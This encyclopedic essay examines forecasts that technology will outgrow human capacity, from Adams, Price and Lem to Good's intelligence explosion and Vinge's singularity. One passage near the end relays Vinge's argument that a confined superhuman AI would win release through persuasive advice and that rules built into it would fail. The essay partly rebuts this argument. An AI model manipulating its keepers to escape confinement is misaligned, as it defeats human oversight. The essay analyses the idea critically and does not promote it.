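# The forecast that technology and knowledge will outgrow human capacity to handle them

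## What the forecast claims

The forecast is that technology and knowledge will eventually grow beyond people's capacity to learn, verify or direct them. Its proponents observe that machines, discoveries and publications have multiplied for centuries, while each person still has only one brain and one lifetime. Historians, mathematicians and novelists have put forward versions of the idea since the nineteenth century. They disagree about when this will happen, what would follow, and even whether it lies in the future at all.

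Most versions rest on an argument with three premises:

1. The stock of technology and knowledge keeps growing.
2. Human capacity grows more slowly.
3. Once the gap is wide enough, technology becomes detached from human control.

"Human capacity" means how much people can handle in a given time with the help of their institutions and tools, such as courts, library catalogues and pocket calculators. "Detachment" means that technology continues and changes without depending on human understanding or decisions. The two premises about growth concern quantities that someone could in principle measure, while the premise about detachment is a claim about cause and effect. A person can accept both premises about growth and still reject the one about detachment. For example, large libraries have long held more books than any reader could finish, without people losing control of them as a result.

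### Absorbing, checking and steering

The word "handle" covers three activities: absorbing knowledge (learning and using it), checking products (judging whether they are sound), and steering systems (deciding what they do next).

Someone can fail at one of these and manage the others. People can check a result without absorbing the knowledge behind it. Finding two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,051 may take a while with pencil and paper, but anyone who can multiply can confirm in a minute that 83 and 97 work, without learning how they were found. Few results are this easy to check. Judging a long medical trial, for example, takes a good part of the knowledge that went into running it. People also commonly steer things they haven't absorbed, as when a city council closes a waterworks whose chemistry no councillor has studied. Understanding or checking something doesn't always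 bring the power to steer it. A driver stuck in traffic can understand how the jam arose and be unable to do anything about it, and an auditor may prove that a company's accounts are false without having the power to stop the next payment.

The activities do depend on one another. If the council closes the waterworks because nobody checked a faulty instrument, it has steered, but badly. A failure of absorbing can cause a failure of checking, and then of steering. Whether it does depends on the case, so anyone who forecasts a general loss of control has to show how one failure leads to the next. Evidence that scientists cannot read everything in their field concerns absorbing, and alone it doesn't show that steering will fail.

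### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage each year. If it starts at V and grows at a continuous rate g, its size after t years is V·e^(gt), and it doubles every (ln 2)/g years, or about 0.69/g.

Logistic growth starts the same way, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, which gives an S-shaped curve. Its percentage growth rate is g(1 − V/K), where V is now the current size and K the ceiling. The early parts of the two curves look alike because the bracket is close to 1 when V is small compared with K. A stock at 1 per cent of its ceiling grows at 99 per cent of the exponential rate, and one at 10 per cent grows at 90 per cent of it. The slowdown becomes hard to miss only near half the ceiling, where the percentage rate has halved.

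The table shows two stocks that both start at 1 and at first double about every five years. One has no ceiling and the other has a ceiling of 100.

| Years | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 15 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 30 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 40 | 256 | 72.1 |

For fifteen years the two curves differ by less than seven per cent, so a statistician whose measurements carry an error of ten per cent could not tell them apart. By year forty, one is more than three times the other. A long record of steady doubling is therefore weaker evidence for continued doubling than it looks. A forecaster needs independent grounds either for expecting a ceiling, such as a shortage of researchers or energy, or for expecting none.

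### When load overtakes capacity

Call the amount that people would have to handle the load, V, growing at rate g, and call human capacity C, growing at rate c. Both need the same unit, for instance hours of reading required and hours of reading available per year. The two are equal when V·e^(gt) = C·e^(ct). Dividing and taking logarithms gives the time until they meet:

t = ln(C/V) / (g − c)

Suppose capacity is four times the load today, the load doubles every 5 years and capacity doubles every 15. Then ln 4 is 1.386, g is 0.1386 and c is 0.0462, so the load reaches capacity in 1.386/0.0924, or 15 years. Counting the doublings gives the same result, since in 15 years the load doubles three times, from 1 to 8, and capacity doubles once, from 4 to 8. After that, the share of the load that people can handle halves every seven and a half years, falling to a quarter by year 30 and a sixteenth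 by year 45.

If load and capacity double equally fast, g − c is zero and load never reaches capacity, however fast both grow. If capacity grows faster, the margin between them widens. The dispute is therefore about the difference between the two growth rates, and a graph of technology's growth alone cannot settle it, however steep the curve.

The size of today's margin matters much less, because the crossover date depends on its logarithm. Raising capacity in the example from four times the load to eight times delays the crossover by only seven and a half years. Small changes in the growth rates matter far more when the rates are close. With the original fourfold margin, the load overtakes capacity after 60 years if capacity doubles every 6 years, after 110 years if it doubles every 5.5 years, and never if it doubles every 4.5 years. An error of half a year in an estimated doubling time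 can therefore determine whether the crossover happens at all, which is a good reason to distrust any exact date.

The formula also assumes that both rates are constant, so it fails if the load follows a logistic curve and levels off below capacity. It treats the two rates as independent, although people may build better tools because the load has grown. Absorbing, checking and steering each have their own load and capacity, so there can be up to three crossover dates. The crossover is only the point where people can no longer handle everything, and the formula doesn't show whether they can then choose the part that matters and leave the rest.

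### Requisite variety

The premise about detachment needs a mechanism by which a shortage of capacity would lead to a loss of control. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, offers one. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found the field, formulated the law of requisite variety, according to which a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that require different responses.

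Suppose a machine can develop eight faults, each needing a different repair. An operator who knows all eight repairs can always fix it, but one who knows only two can fix at most two of the faults, regardless of practice or goodwill. The other six lead to results nobody wanted.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn's entry in the online cybernetics encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the general form V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the regulator's responses and V(E) that of the results. K is buffering, the variety that dies out without any action by the regulator. Each is easiest to count in bits, so eight possibilities make three bits and two make one. For the operator with two repairs and no buffering, the results keep at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits, which means at least four different outcomes where the owner wanted one.

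The argument for the forecast is that new technology brings new kinds of problems. If these kinds multiply faster than the responses people have ready, then beyond some point people cannot control the outcome, whatever their intentions. The inference is sound when its conditions hold, but they hold in fewer cases than it first appears.

The law concerns the number of disturbances that call for different responses, not the total number of disturbances. A million faults that can all be fixed by the same repair need only one response. If the eight faults in the example fell into two groups of four, each with a common remedy, the operator with two repairs could fix them all. An off switch is the extreme case, a single response to every fault, but it is only adequate if the owner can do without the machine.

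Buffering also matters more than the slogan "only variety can destroy variety" suggests. Principia Cybernetica Web points out that the popular version of the law, in which the controller's variety must equal or exceed that of the disturbances, leaves out the buffering term K and does not hold in general. The counterexample is a bacterium looking for food and avoiding poison. It copes with a quite complex environment using only two actions: increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements.

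Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the principle of requisite variety a limited tautology, true by construction where its assumptions apply but mistaken as a general empirical law. He worried that engineers who believe in it may overlook good designs for controllers. Even on his view, matching responses to disturbances remains one strategy among several. For the forecast, this means that the principle can explain how people might lose control of a particular system, once someone has counted the disturbances and the responses, but cannot show that growth in general leads to such a loss.

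### Early statements

Henry Adams, an American historian, set out one of the first quantitative versions in *A Law of Acceleration*, dated 1904. He chose coal as a gauge of social progress and estimated that the useful power the world drew from it doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a sixty-four-fold increase. He cross-checked this against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower, and by halving that figure every ten years he got 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. The nineteenth-century part of his law rests on these rough measurements, and the rest is extrapolation. He acknowledged that he had no such series for the centuries before 1800 and assumed a slower doubling. He then proposed a law of squares for the mind because it was "simple and convenient", and conceded that other formulas would do as well.

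Adams argued that minds were falling behind in their ability to absorb knowledge. He wrote that the average mind had already succumbed by 1850, and that by 1900 scarcely one or two hundred people in the world could follow the mathematics of the leading scientists. If science went on doubling or quadrupling its complexities every ten years, he thought, even mathematics would soon prove inadequate. But he also reported that the number of people engaged in scientific and technical discovery had risen from a few scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905. A rise from 150 to 9,600 would fit that description and match the sixty-four-fold growth of coal power. His figures are too imprecise to show that a whole society's capacity grew more slowly than the load on it.

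He expected every American alive in the year 2000 to know how to control unlimited power and to think in complexities that no earlier mind could imagine. He did not predict a loss of control. He considered several possible outcomes for the mind under acceleration: it might reach a new equilibrium, dissipate like a meteor in the atmosphere, or reach a limit to its growth as a plant does (logistic growth). He concluded that nothing yet proved the mind would fail to react, "but it would need to jump".

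The best-known early remark belongs to John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and the theory of computing. In the memorial article *John von Neumann*, his friend and colleague Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence, but it supports only limited conclusions. Ulam was paraphrasing, and he gave no date for the conversation, described no mechanism and made no claim about machines that think. He had told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he wrote the first draft in haste to meet a deadline, though he still had time to make changes (Ulam, 1957). The metaphor is apt, but it suggests unpredictability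 more than infinite growth, because in mathematics a function settles towards no value, finite or infinite, near an essential singularity.

The same article contains a more exact observation about absorbing. Von Neumann regretted, Ulam reports, that no one brain could any longer have more than a passing knowledge of more than a third of pure mathematics. That limit binds individuals. Three such people with different specialities could between them cover the field, at least in passing, and this is why a measure of human capacity has to include institutions as well as heads. (They would still have to understand one another.)

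The American journalist Alvin Toffler popularized the idea. He coined the term "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article, according to Kirkus Reviews (1970), and spent the next five years on the book *Future Shock* (1970). The book defines the term as disorientation caused by the premature arrival of the future, and compares it to culture shock without a home to return to. Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each, of which people spent 650 in caves. This comparison illustrates only the rate of change, so the claim about human capacity needs separate evidence. According to a summary by EBSCO, a reference publisher, Toffler looked for it in clinical studies suggesting that overstimulation and radical changes in life can damage body and mind.

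Toffler is concerned with the strain on people who cannot absorb change, and he feared they would become less and less able to deal rationally with their surroundings. The critic Gioia argues in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* that the exact opposite of this forecast happened. He adds that the upheavals of the 1960s came from people and had little to do with machines. The book's argument is weak on this point, since a society can be in turmoil for reasons unrelated to the growth of its technology.

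### Four views and three questions

Adams, von Neumann and Toffler all thought change was accelerating, but they left the rest of the argument vague. Other writers, some of them before Toffler's book appeared, have made it more precise in four incompatible ways.

One view is that knowledge outgrows its users and progress stalls, because science runs short of people to process what it produces. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem worked this out in the most detail, in 1964. A second view is that machine intelligence takes over invention and causes runaway growth, perhaps hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself rises as the stock of knowledge grows. A third group of writers holds that technology already directs itself, so it has detached from human control without any future crossover. A fourth view is that human capacity grows with the load, because each generation of tools and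 institutions helps people handle the next, so the gap on which the forecast depends may never open.

These views differ on whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, whether people can still check what is produced, and whether failing to understand a system means losing control of it.

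## The view that knowledge outgrows its users and progress stalls

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, supplied many of the numbers behind this view. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he measured how fast science had grown and argued that the growth would have to slow within a century. A year later, in *Summa Technologiae*, Lem asked what happens to a civilization once it has no more people to send into research. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter and the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon later made related arguments about whole societies, which can run short of tax revenue and workable reforms as well as scientists.

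### What Price counted

Price wanted a definition of science that anyone with a library catalogue could apply. In *The Chicago lectures*, a broadcast series, he defined science as what appears in scientific journals, papers, reports and books, and a scientist as anyone who has ever written or co-written a paper in a scientific journal. This excludes research that governments keep secret and much of engineering, which often ends in a product or process that nobody describes in a paper. His growth rates therefore apply to published science, and only indirectly to machines.

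He first estimated that the number of journals had grown by about 5 per cent a year since the seventeenth century, doubling roughly every 15 years and multiplying by ten every 50. At that rate, the number would grow by a factor of about 100,000 over two and a half centuries. But he reckoned that two out of every three journals had closed, leaving only about 35,000 in the world.

Other ways of counting gave other doubling times. The economist Hanson (1998), in *Re: Why growth may stay slow*, quotes Price's comparison of them. Everything that meets a minimal definition of science doubles in about 10 years, a more selective count of published work and its authors in 15, and very high-quality work in about 20. Over 60 years, the loosest count grows 64-fold and the strictest eightfold. On these figures, excellent work grew as the square root of the total, so the total had to quadruple for excellent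 work to double.

Price's most quoted remark, which Today in Science History reproduces, is that 80 to 90 per cent of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. This follows almost directly from the doubling times. Suppose the number of people entering science doubles every 15 years and each lives for another 45. Three doublings fit into 45 years, so people who entered more than 45 years ago make up one-eighth of the total, and the other 87.5 per cent are still alive. The calculation gives the same result for any date during steady growth. As The New York Review of Books pointed out in a discussion of Price's book, from the beginning most scientists have been recent ones. The remark therefore doesn't show that anything unusual was happening in the 1960s.

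### Why Price expected an S-curve

In their foreword to the 1986 edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the sociologist Robert Merton and the information scientist Eugene Garfield stress that Price cared less about the exponential growth of science than about its logistic character, meaning that it had to level off. Science had grown about 100,000-fold in three centuries. Price argued that it could not grow another hundredfold in the same way, because there would then be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog", and paying them would take twice as much money as there was. He concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away. This is roughly consistent with his doubling times, since a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or 66 years at the 10-year rate and 100 years at the 15-year rate.

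The argument proves that growth must slow, but not when, because nobody knows how many scientists a society can support. If the limit is 2 per cent of the population instead of all of it, the number of scientists would reach it 5.6 doublings sooner, which is 56 years if the number doubles every 10 years.

Price therefore looked for signs that the bend had begun. In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951), he had found that the running total of physics papers doubled every 10 or 11 years and followed an exponential curve closely between the world wars. Growth in a narrower field, the mathematics of determinants and matrices, had slowed from exponential to linear. By the time of his lectures, he thought growth might be slowing in whole countries too. He observed that new fields and newly developing countries grew very fast, while the United States and the Soviet Union showed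 possible signs of saturation, in that they had trouble finding enough highly talented people and the cost of employing them was rising rapidly. In the Polish journal *Organon*, Price (1965) dated the start of the deterioration to about 1950 and expected a virtual breakdown between 1980 and 1995.

That breakdown did not show up in the world's total output of papers. *The Scientization of Science 1900–2020* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2025) praises Price's technical brilliance but calls his prediction of a plateau "ultimately incorrect". An article by Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, quoted on the scholarly publishing website Digital Scholarship, also concludes that publication appears to be continuing on an exponential curve.

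Price gave a partial answer in 1965. He allowed that developing countries might keep world growth going after the leading ones had slowed down. Each country could follow its own S-curve while the sum of the curves went on rising, as long as new countries kept joining. This keeps the logistic pattern but gives up the predicted date of saturation, because forecasters can infer little about the world from saturation in the United States if new curves can always start. Growth cannot continue this way indefinitely, though, because the world has a limited number of countries and people. The physicist Goodstein (1994) made the general point again in *The Big Crunch*, comparing science to a universe whose expansion must eventually end.

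### Lem's information barrier

Lem starts from the cybernetic principle that any channel, such as a telephone line, can carry only a limited amount of information in a given time. He regards science as the channel that connects a civilization with the outside world and with itself. The amount of information it must carry grows exponentially, since each discovery leads to a series of others. To keep up, the civilization has to add capacity by recruiting more scientists, but they produce more information, which takes still more scientists to process.

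This loop can continue only while there are more people to recruit. After that, science can grow no faster than the population, while the amount of information it would have to handle keeps growing. Lem calls this point the "information barrier", or the "megabyte bomb".

Beyond the barrier, unexplored questions accumulate. Lem compares scientists to a line of people advancing into an ever wider space. Unless newcomers keep joining, the line stretches and gaps open. Scientists have always missed things because they didn't suspect there was anything to find. With too few people, they would also have to abandon questions they knew about. For example, they might realize that they could detect something if they first studied half a dozen other phenomena, but have nobody free to study them.

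He thought the thinning had already begun in physics. He writes that Röntgen's discovery of X-rays drew in a considerable share of the world's physicists, whereas by the 1960s an equally significant discovery attracted only a fraction of one per cent of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the share of physicists working on a discovery can fall steeply while their number stays the same. If the number of physicists doubled every ten years between 1895 and 1965, it grew 128-fold, and half a per cent of physicists in 1965 would be as many people as 64 per cent of them in 1895.

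Theory runs ahead of industry, according to Lem, so technology could keep advancing for another hundred years or so by drawing on unused results before a developmental crisis set in. He put technological improvement at 6 per cent a year worldwide and observed that even this rate left the needs of much of humanity unmet. Because the population was growing, he argued, a slowdown would lead to decline. He did not mean that civilization would fall. He saw the explosive growth of the past three hundred years as one stage in its history and thought science would survive in another form.

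The crisis Lem describes is mainly a failure to absorb new knowledge. It also limits itself, which the general forecast doesn't account for, because when science runs out of people, it produces less for anyone to handle. His civilization ends up with too little new technology rather than too much. Control becomes an issue later and indirectly, when Lem suggests that extreme specialization might break science apart and, as a result, a civilization might lose its ability to keep itself in balance.

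### What Lem's figures imply

Lem gives a doubling time of 15 years for scientific journals, 10 for scientists and 30 for discoveries. He expected the growth curve to bend 30 to 70 years after he wrote, between 1994 and 2034, a period that has not yet ended. In his notes to the chapter, he names Price's earlier book *Science since Babylon* as an example of his sources, so where his figures agree with Price's, they do not independently confirm them.

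With the number of scientists doubling every 10 years and the number of discoveries every 30, discoveries per scientist halve every 15 years. After t years, scientists have multiplied by 2^(t/10) and discoveries by 2^(t/30), so discoveries per scientist have changed by a factor of 2^(t/30) / 2^(t/10) = 2^(−t/15).

| Years | Scientists | Discoveries | Discoveries per scientist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
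| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1/2 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 60 | 64 | 4 | 1/16 |

In 30 years the number of scientists grows eightfold and the number of discoveries only doubles, so each scientist makes a quarter as many as before. Price's figures imply a smaller decline. If the number of scientists doubles every 10 years and the amount of very good work doubles every 20, the amount per scientist falls to about 35 per cent of its original level in 30 years.

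Lem doesn't explain how anyone counted the discoveries. A discovery's importance often becomes clear only decades later, so a historian's list is likely to leave out recent ones, which makes growth look slower than it was.

Even if Lem's figures are right, what happens when the supply of scientists runs out depends on why each scientist was finding less. One possible reason is crowding. With more people in a field, more of them duplicate each other's work, and the later recruits may be less able. In that case, the yearly number of discoveries levels off once the number of scientists stops growing. The other possibility is that the easier discoveries have already been made, so the remaining ones take more work. On Lem's figures, output per scientist falls to a quarter each time the stock of discoveries doubles. If that relation continues to hold and the number of scientists stays fixed, the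 yearly number of discoveries drops to about 47 per cent of its former level in the next 30 years, then keeps falling more slowly. Lem's figures fit both explanations, because the number of scientists and the stock of discoveries grew at the same time in his data.

Some of Lem's other numbers are wrong by his own arithmetic. He writes that there were around 100,000 scientific journals and would be a million in the year 2000. Price estimated that 35,000 journals survived, which implies that roughly 100,000 had ever been founded, and Lem probably mistook this for the number still in print. Even starting from 100,000 journals in 1964, doubling every 15 years would have produced only about 530,000 by 2000.

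Lem also says that at the current pace every inhabitant of the Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. The number of scientists would double five times in that period, growing 32-fold, so there would have to have been about 100 million scientists in 1964, when the world had some 3.3 billion people. If there were actually two million, reaching that point would take about 107 years, even with no population growth. The mistake doesn't affect his claim that the growth must end, but it removes one reason for expecting it to end so soon.

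### The lottery argument

Lem imagines a sceptic who sees no great danger in this, since scientists have always neglected some phenomena and intelligent planning could keep large numbers of experts working on the main problems. Lem replies that nobody knows in advance which problems those are. He compares research to a lottery with a million tickets, of which a thousand win. A group that buys every ticket is certain to get all the prizes, but if it buys only half of them, it may win nothing. Humanity has so far been able to pursue nearly every line of research it could think of. Beyond the barrier it would have to choose, and the fields it dropped might turn out to be the ones that mattered.

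The example fails if taken literally. If the winning tickets are scattered at random, half the tickets will almost certainly contain about 500 winners, give or take 30. The chance that they contain none is less than one in 10^301. On this model, a civilization that dropped half its research at random would lose about half its discoveries, a serious but largely predictable loss.

The argument is much stronger if discoveries cluster in certain fields and some are worth far more than others. Suppose ten of the discoveries lead to the next source of energy and all ten belong to one field. A planner who closes half the fields without knowing this has an even chance of losing all ten, even though the total number of discoveries falls only by half.

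Lem himself is writing about energy. His sceptic points out that a civilization, unlike a star, can switch to a new fuel when the old one runs out. Lem answers that it must first acquire the necessary knowledge. If coal and oil had run out at the end of the nineteenth century, he argues, people would have been highly unlikely to develop atomic technology in the middle of the twentieth, because the work took enormous amounts of power. He adds that each switch has required more energy than the one before, so a civilization that waits until its fuel is nearly gone may not have enough left for the research.

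How much this weakens the case for planning depends on how well planners can guess. Lem points to X-rays and penicillin as accidental discoveries, and he claims that technological progress always comes from pure research with no practical aim, while the reverse is extremely rare. That claim is too strong, since engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot helped found thermodynamics by studying them. Lucky accidents show that planners will miss some important discoveries, but not that planners do no better than chance. A planner who is right somewhat more often than chance, and who keeps a few people in every field in case the guesses are wrong, would lose much less than Lem's lottery suggests.

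### Artificial scientists

The most serious objection to the information barrier is that if machines can do research, the size of the human population no longer limits the number of scientists. Lem considered this in 1964 and thought that artificial researchers would only continue the old strategy of adding more scientists. Their number couldn't increase infinitely either, so they would delay the crisis without overcoming it.

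This reply is correct, but Lem concedes more than he seems to notice, since a delay can be very long. If the amount of information doubles every 15 years, machines that raise the capacity of science a millionfold would delay the barrier by about 300 years. That would move the forecast from the next 30 to 70 years to several centuries from now.

Lem gives a better answer when he discusses an "information farm", a hypothetical system that would extract knowledge directly from nature, without passing it through a human or electronic brain. This would be a breakthrough, and it is one of his three ways out of the crisis, along with retreating into an artificial world and narrowing research to a few fields. The farm would remove the shortage of researchers, but Lem warns that if it ran too far ahead of its society, nobody could understand or sort its results. A medieval society that suddenly received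 twentieth-century knowledge of atomic technology, cybernetics and radio astronomy could not absorb or use even a small fraction of it, and would be even less able to decide sensibly which of these technologies to develop.

### Declining returns on complexity

Lem's argument depends on a limited supply of people. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter reaches a similar conclusion from diminishing returns alone. He argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists, laws and layers of organization that take energy, labour or money to maintain. People tend to adopt the easiest and most effective solutions first, so the marginal return on complexity, meaning the benefit from the last unit of resources spent on it, eventually declines. A society in this position has little to spare for the next emergency and is more likely to collapse.

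Rulers might not notice in time that new tax collectors cost more than they bring in, because total revenue can still rise. In a hypothetical kingdom, each collector costs 60 bushels of grain a year. The first hundred collectors bring in 1,000 bushels each, the next hundred 400 each, and a third hundred only 50 each. Hiring the third hundred raises total revenue from 140,000 bushels to 145,000, but they cost 6,000 bushels and bring in 5,000, leaving the kingdom 1,000 bushels worse off.

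The western Roman Empire is one of Tainter's main cases. Conquest was highly profitable at first. After seizing the treasury of Macedonia in 167 BC, the Romans could stop taxing themselves, and annexing the kingdom of Pergamon a few decades later let them double the state budget. These gains came only once, but Rome then had to garrison and govern the conquered lands every year. Once expansion slowed, it had to pay for this mostly from the yearly harvest.

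When a crisis came, the emperors had no reserves. From Nero's reign onwards they repeatedly reduced the silver in the coinage, and by about AD 270 it contained less than 5 per cent. Diocletian and Constantine then held the empire together with a larger army, a larger bureaucracy and heavier taxes. Some farmers abandoned land that could no longer support the taxes on it, which left fewer taxpayers to fund the state. Tainter argues that the Romans were by then paying more and more just to keep what they already had.

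The sequence fits his thesis well, but it also fits other explanations, such as invasion and civil war. The eastern half of the empire is a useful comparison, since it had much the same institutions and outlived the western half by almost a thousand years. Tainter puts this down to the East's greater wealth and more defensible position. That is plausible, but it means that the outcome depends on a society's income and enemies as well as its complexity. The thesis is also hard to test in advance, because complexity has no agreed unit, and a historian who already knows that a state fell can easily find rising costs in the years before.

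The main theoretical objection is that returns decline only while technology stays the same. A new invention or source of energy can make complexity worthwhile again, as coal and oil did for industrial Europe. Tainter accepts this but replies that innovation itself requires resources and has declining returns. He applies the thesis to research and education in industrial countries as well as to ancient empires. Escaping declining returns once therefore doesn't guarantee a second escape, since each may need a larger investment in research than the last. This reply depends on Lem's claim about discoveries per scientist, and it fails if research keeps its productivity.

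### The ingenuity gap

Homer-Dixon extends the argument further, to everyone who has to solve practical problems. In *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000) he defines ingenuity as ideas that people can apply to technical and social problems, and he compares how much of it a society needs with how much it can supply. The need grows as societies become more crowded, faster and more tightly connected, because they face more difficult problems and have less time to solve them. When supply falls behind, an ingenuity gap opens. To close it, people have to put new ideas into practice as well as come up with them.

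He opens the book with United Airlines Flight 232, which lost all its hydraulic systems over Iowa in 1989 after an engine failed. The pilots could no longer steer with the normal controls. With the help of an off-duty instructor on board, they worked out how to steer by varying the power of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people survived the crash landing. The crew needed far more ingenuity than their training had prepared them for, and they needed it in under an hour. In terms of requisite variety, they had lost almost all their usual responses and had to invent new ones before the next disturbance.

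A central distinction in the book is between technical ingenuity, which produces things like drought-resistant crops, and social ingenuity, which produces working markets, courts and governments. Homer-Dixon thinks social ingenuity is often the scarcer of the two, and that technical ingenuity depends on it. An excellent new crop, for example, won't feed many people if farmers can't get credit to buy the seed or officials steal the fertilizer. A country can therefore have plenty of scientists and still fall behind, which neither Price's counts nor Lem's would reveal.

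Many economists would object that when water or oil becomes scarce, its price rises, so inventors have more to gain from finding a substitute and the supply of ingenuity rises with the need for it. Homer-Dixon agrees that this often happens, but he argues that it depends on institutions that scarcity can damage. If water is scarce, powerful groups may focus on securing their own share and block reforms that would raise its price or distribute it more fairly. The supply of social ingenuity then falls while the need for it grows.

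This is a convincing account of how a particular country can get into trouble, but it doesn't show that the world as a whole is falling behind. Nobody has a common unit for measuring the ingenuity a society needs and the ingenuity it has, so people can usually identify a gap only after something has gone wrong, and they can't tell whether the gap is widening from one decade to the next.

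## The view that machine intelligence makes growth run away

Lem treated artificial scientists as extra staff, who could only postpone the crisis. Other writers, in his time and since, have argued that machines able to do research could, unlike extra staff, design better machines, so the supply of thinking would grow even if the number of people did not. On this view, technology outruns human capacity because progress becomes too fast, whereas Lem feared that progress would become too slow.

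### Good's feedback loop

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good opens by claiming that the survival of humanity depends on building such a machine early, so he saw it as a necessity as well as a danger. His reasoning has five steps:

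1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

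Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the argument doesn't depend on the date.

The third step follows from the first two, but the definition only compares the machine with individual people, and companies use thousands of engineers to design computers. A machine that outperforms any one of those engineers may not outperform all of them together. Good's argument therefore requires either many copies of the machine or a machine far more capable than any one person.

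The fourth step is the weak one. As the philosopher Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good assumes that the process can repeat, with each machine designing a better successor. Even if it does, improvement at every step is not enough for an explosion. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1, the first improvement adds 0.5, and each later improvement adds half as much as the one before. The machines then reach 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, but never reach 2. If instead each machine is twice as able as the last but takes two years to design, ability grows 32-fold in ten years, which is fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

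Growth runs away in the strict sense only if the rounds of improvement also get shorter. Ord describes a model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, in which computers do the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The computers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. Real machines cannot keep doubling in speed forever, but the model specifies how large each improvement is and how long it takes, which Good left out.

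### Vinge's limit to prediction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made "the Singularity" a common name for this event. Speaking at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, named four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers might become "awake" and more intelligent than people
- large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same
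- links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman
- biologists might improve the human intellect directly

The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. On that basis Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

He expected progress to speed up sharply afterwards and compared the change to the arrival of human beings. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can try out actions in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought greater intelligence would bring a similar jump and that people's existing models of the world would then stop working, which is why he chose the word "singularity".

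Vinge noticed that von Neumann had used the word "singularity" for ordinary technological progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He took this alternative from the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted an end to progress, and it closely resembles Lem's crisis. Vinge wrote that it would begin with hardware performance leveling off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further. Processor clock speeds did largely stop rising in about 2005, but manufacturers kept increasing computing power per dollar by putting more processors on each chip.

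He also argued that people would be unable to control a superhuman machine, and that locking it up would fail because its keepers would want its advice. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. In one week of the masters' time, the prisoner would have some 19,000 years to devise "helpful advice" that leads to release. The argument is convincing if the masters act on advice they cannot check. It is much weaker if they accept only results that are easy to verify, such as the factors of 8,051, though they would then lose most of what made the machine worth building.

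Vinge argues that building rules into the machine would also fail, because effective rules would make it less capable and competition would favour more dangerous versions. He adds that a government ban would only ensure that someone else got such machines first. This reasoning assumes that safety always reduces ability and that buyers care only about ability. The second assumption fails in aviation, where few passengers would buy a ticket on a faster airliner that often crashed. It is more plausible for weapons, whose buyers may accept large risks to keep up with a rival.

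Vinge had hoped that raising human intelligence would be safer than building separate machines, but by the end of the essay he was less sure. He worried that improved individuals would form a sinister elite and keep the deadly competitiveness that people inherited from evolution.

### Kurzweil's succession of technologies

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil argues from historical trends. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he claims that evolution, first in living things and then in technology, uses the products of each stage to create the next, so it speeds up. He says that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but a new one then takes over. His main example is computing, which passed from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. By his count, the computing speed available for a given price doubled every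 three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

He also claimed that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic roughly works. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years, while a smoothly rising rate gives about 14,800. But nobody knows how to measure a year's worth of progress across medicine, transport and computing together. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil put human-level machine intelligence in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

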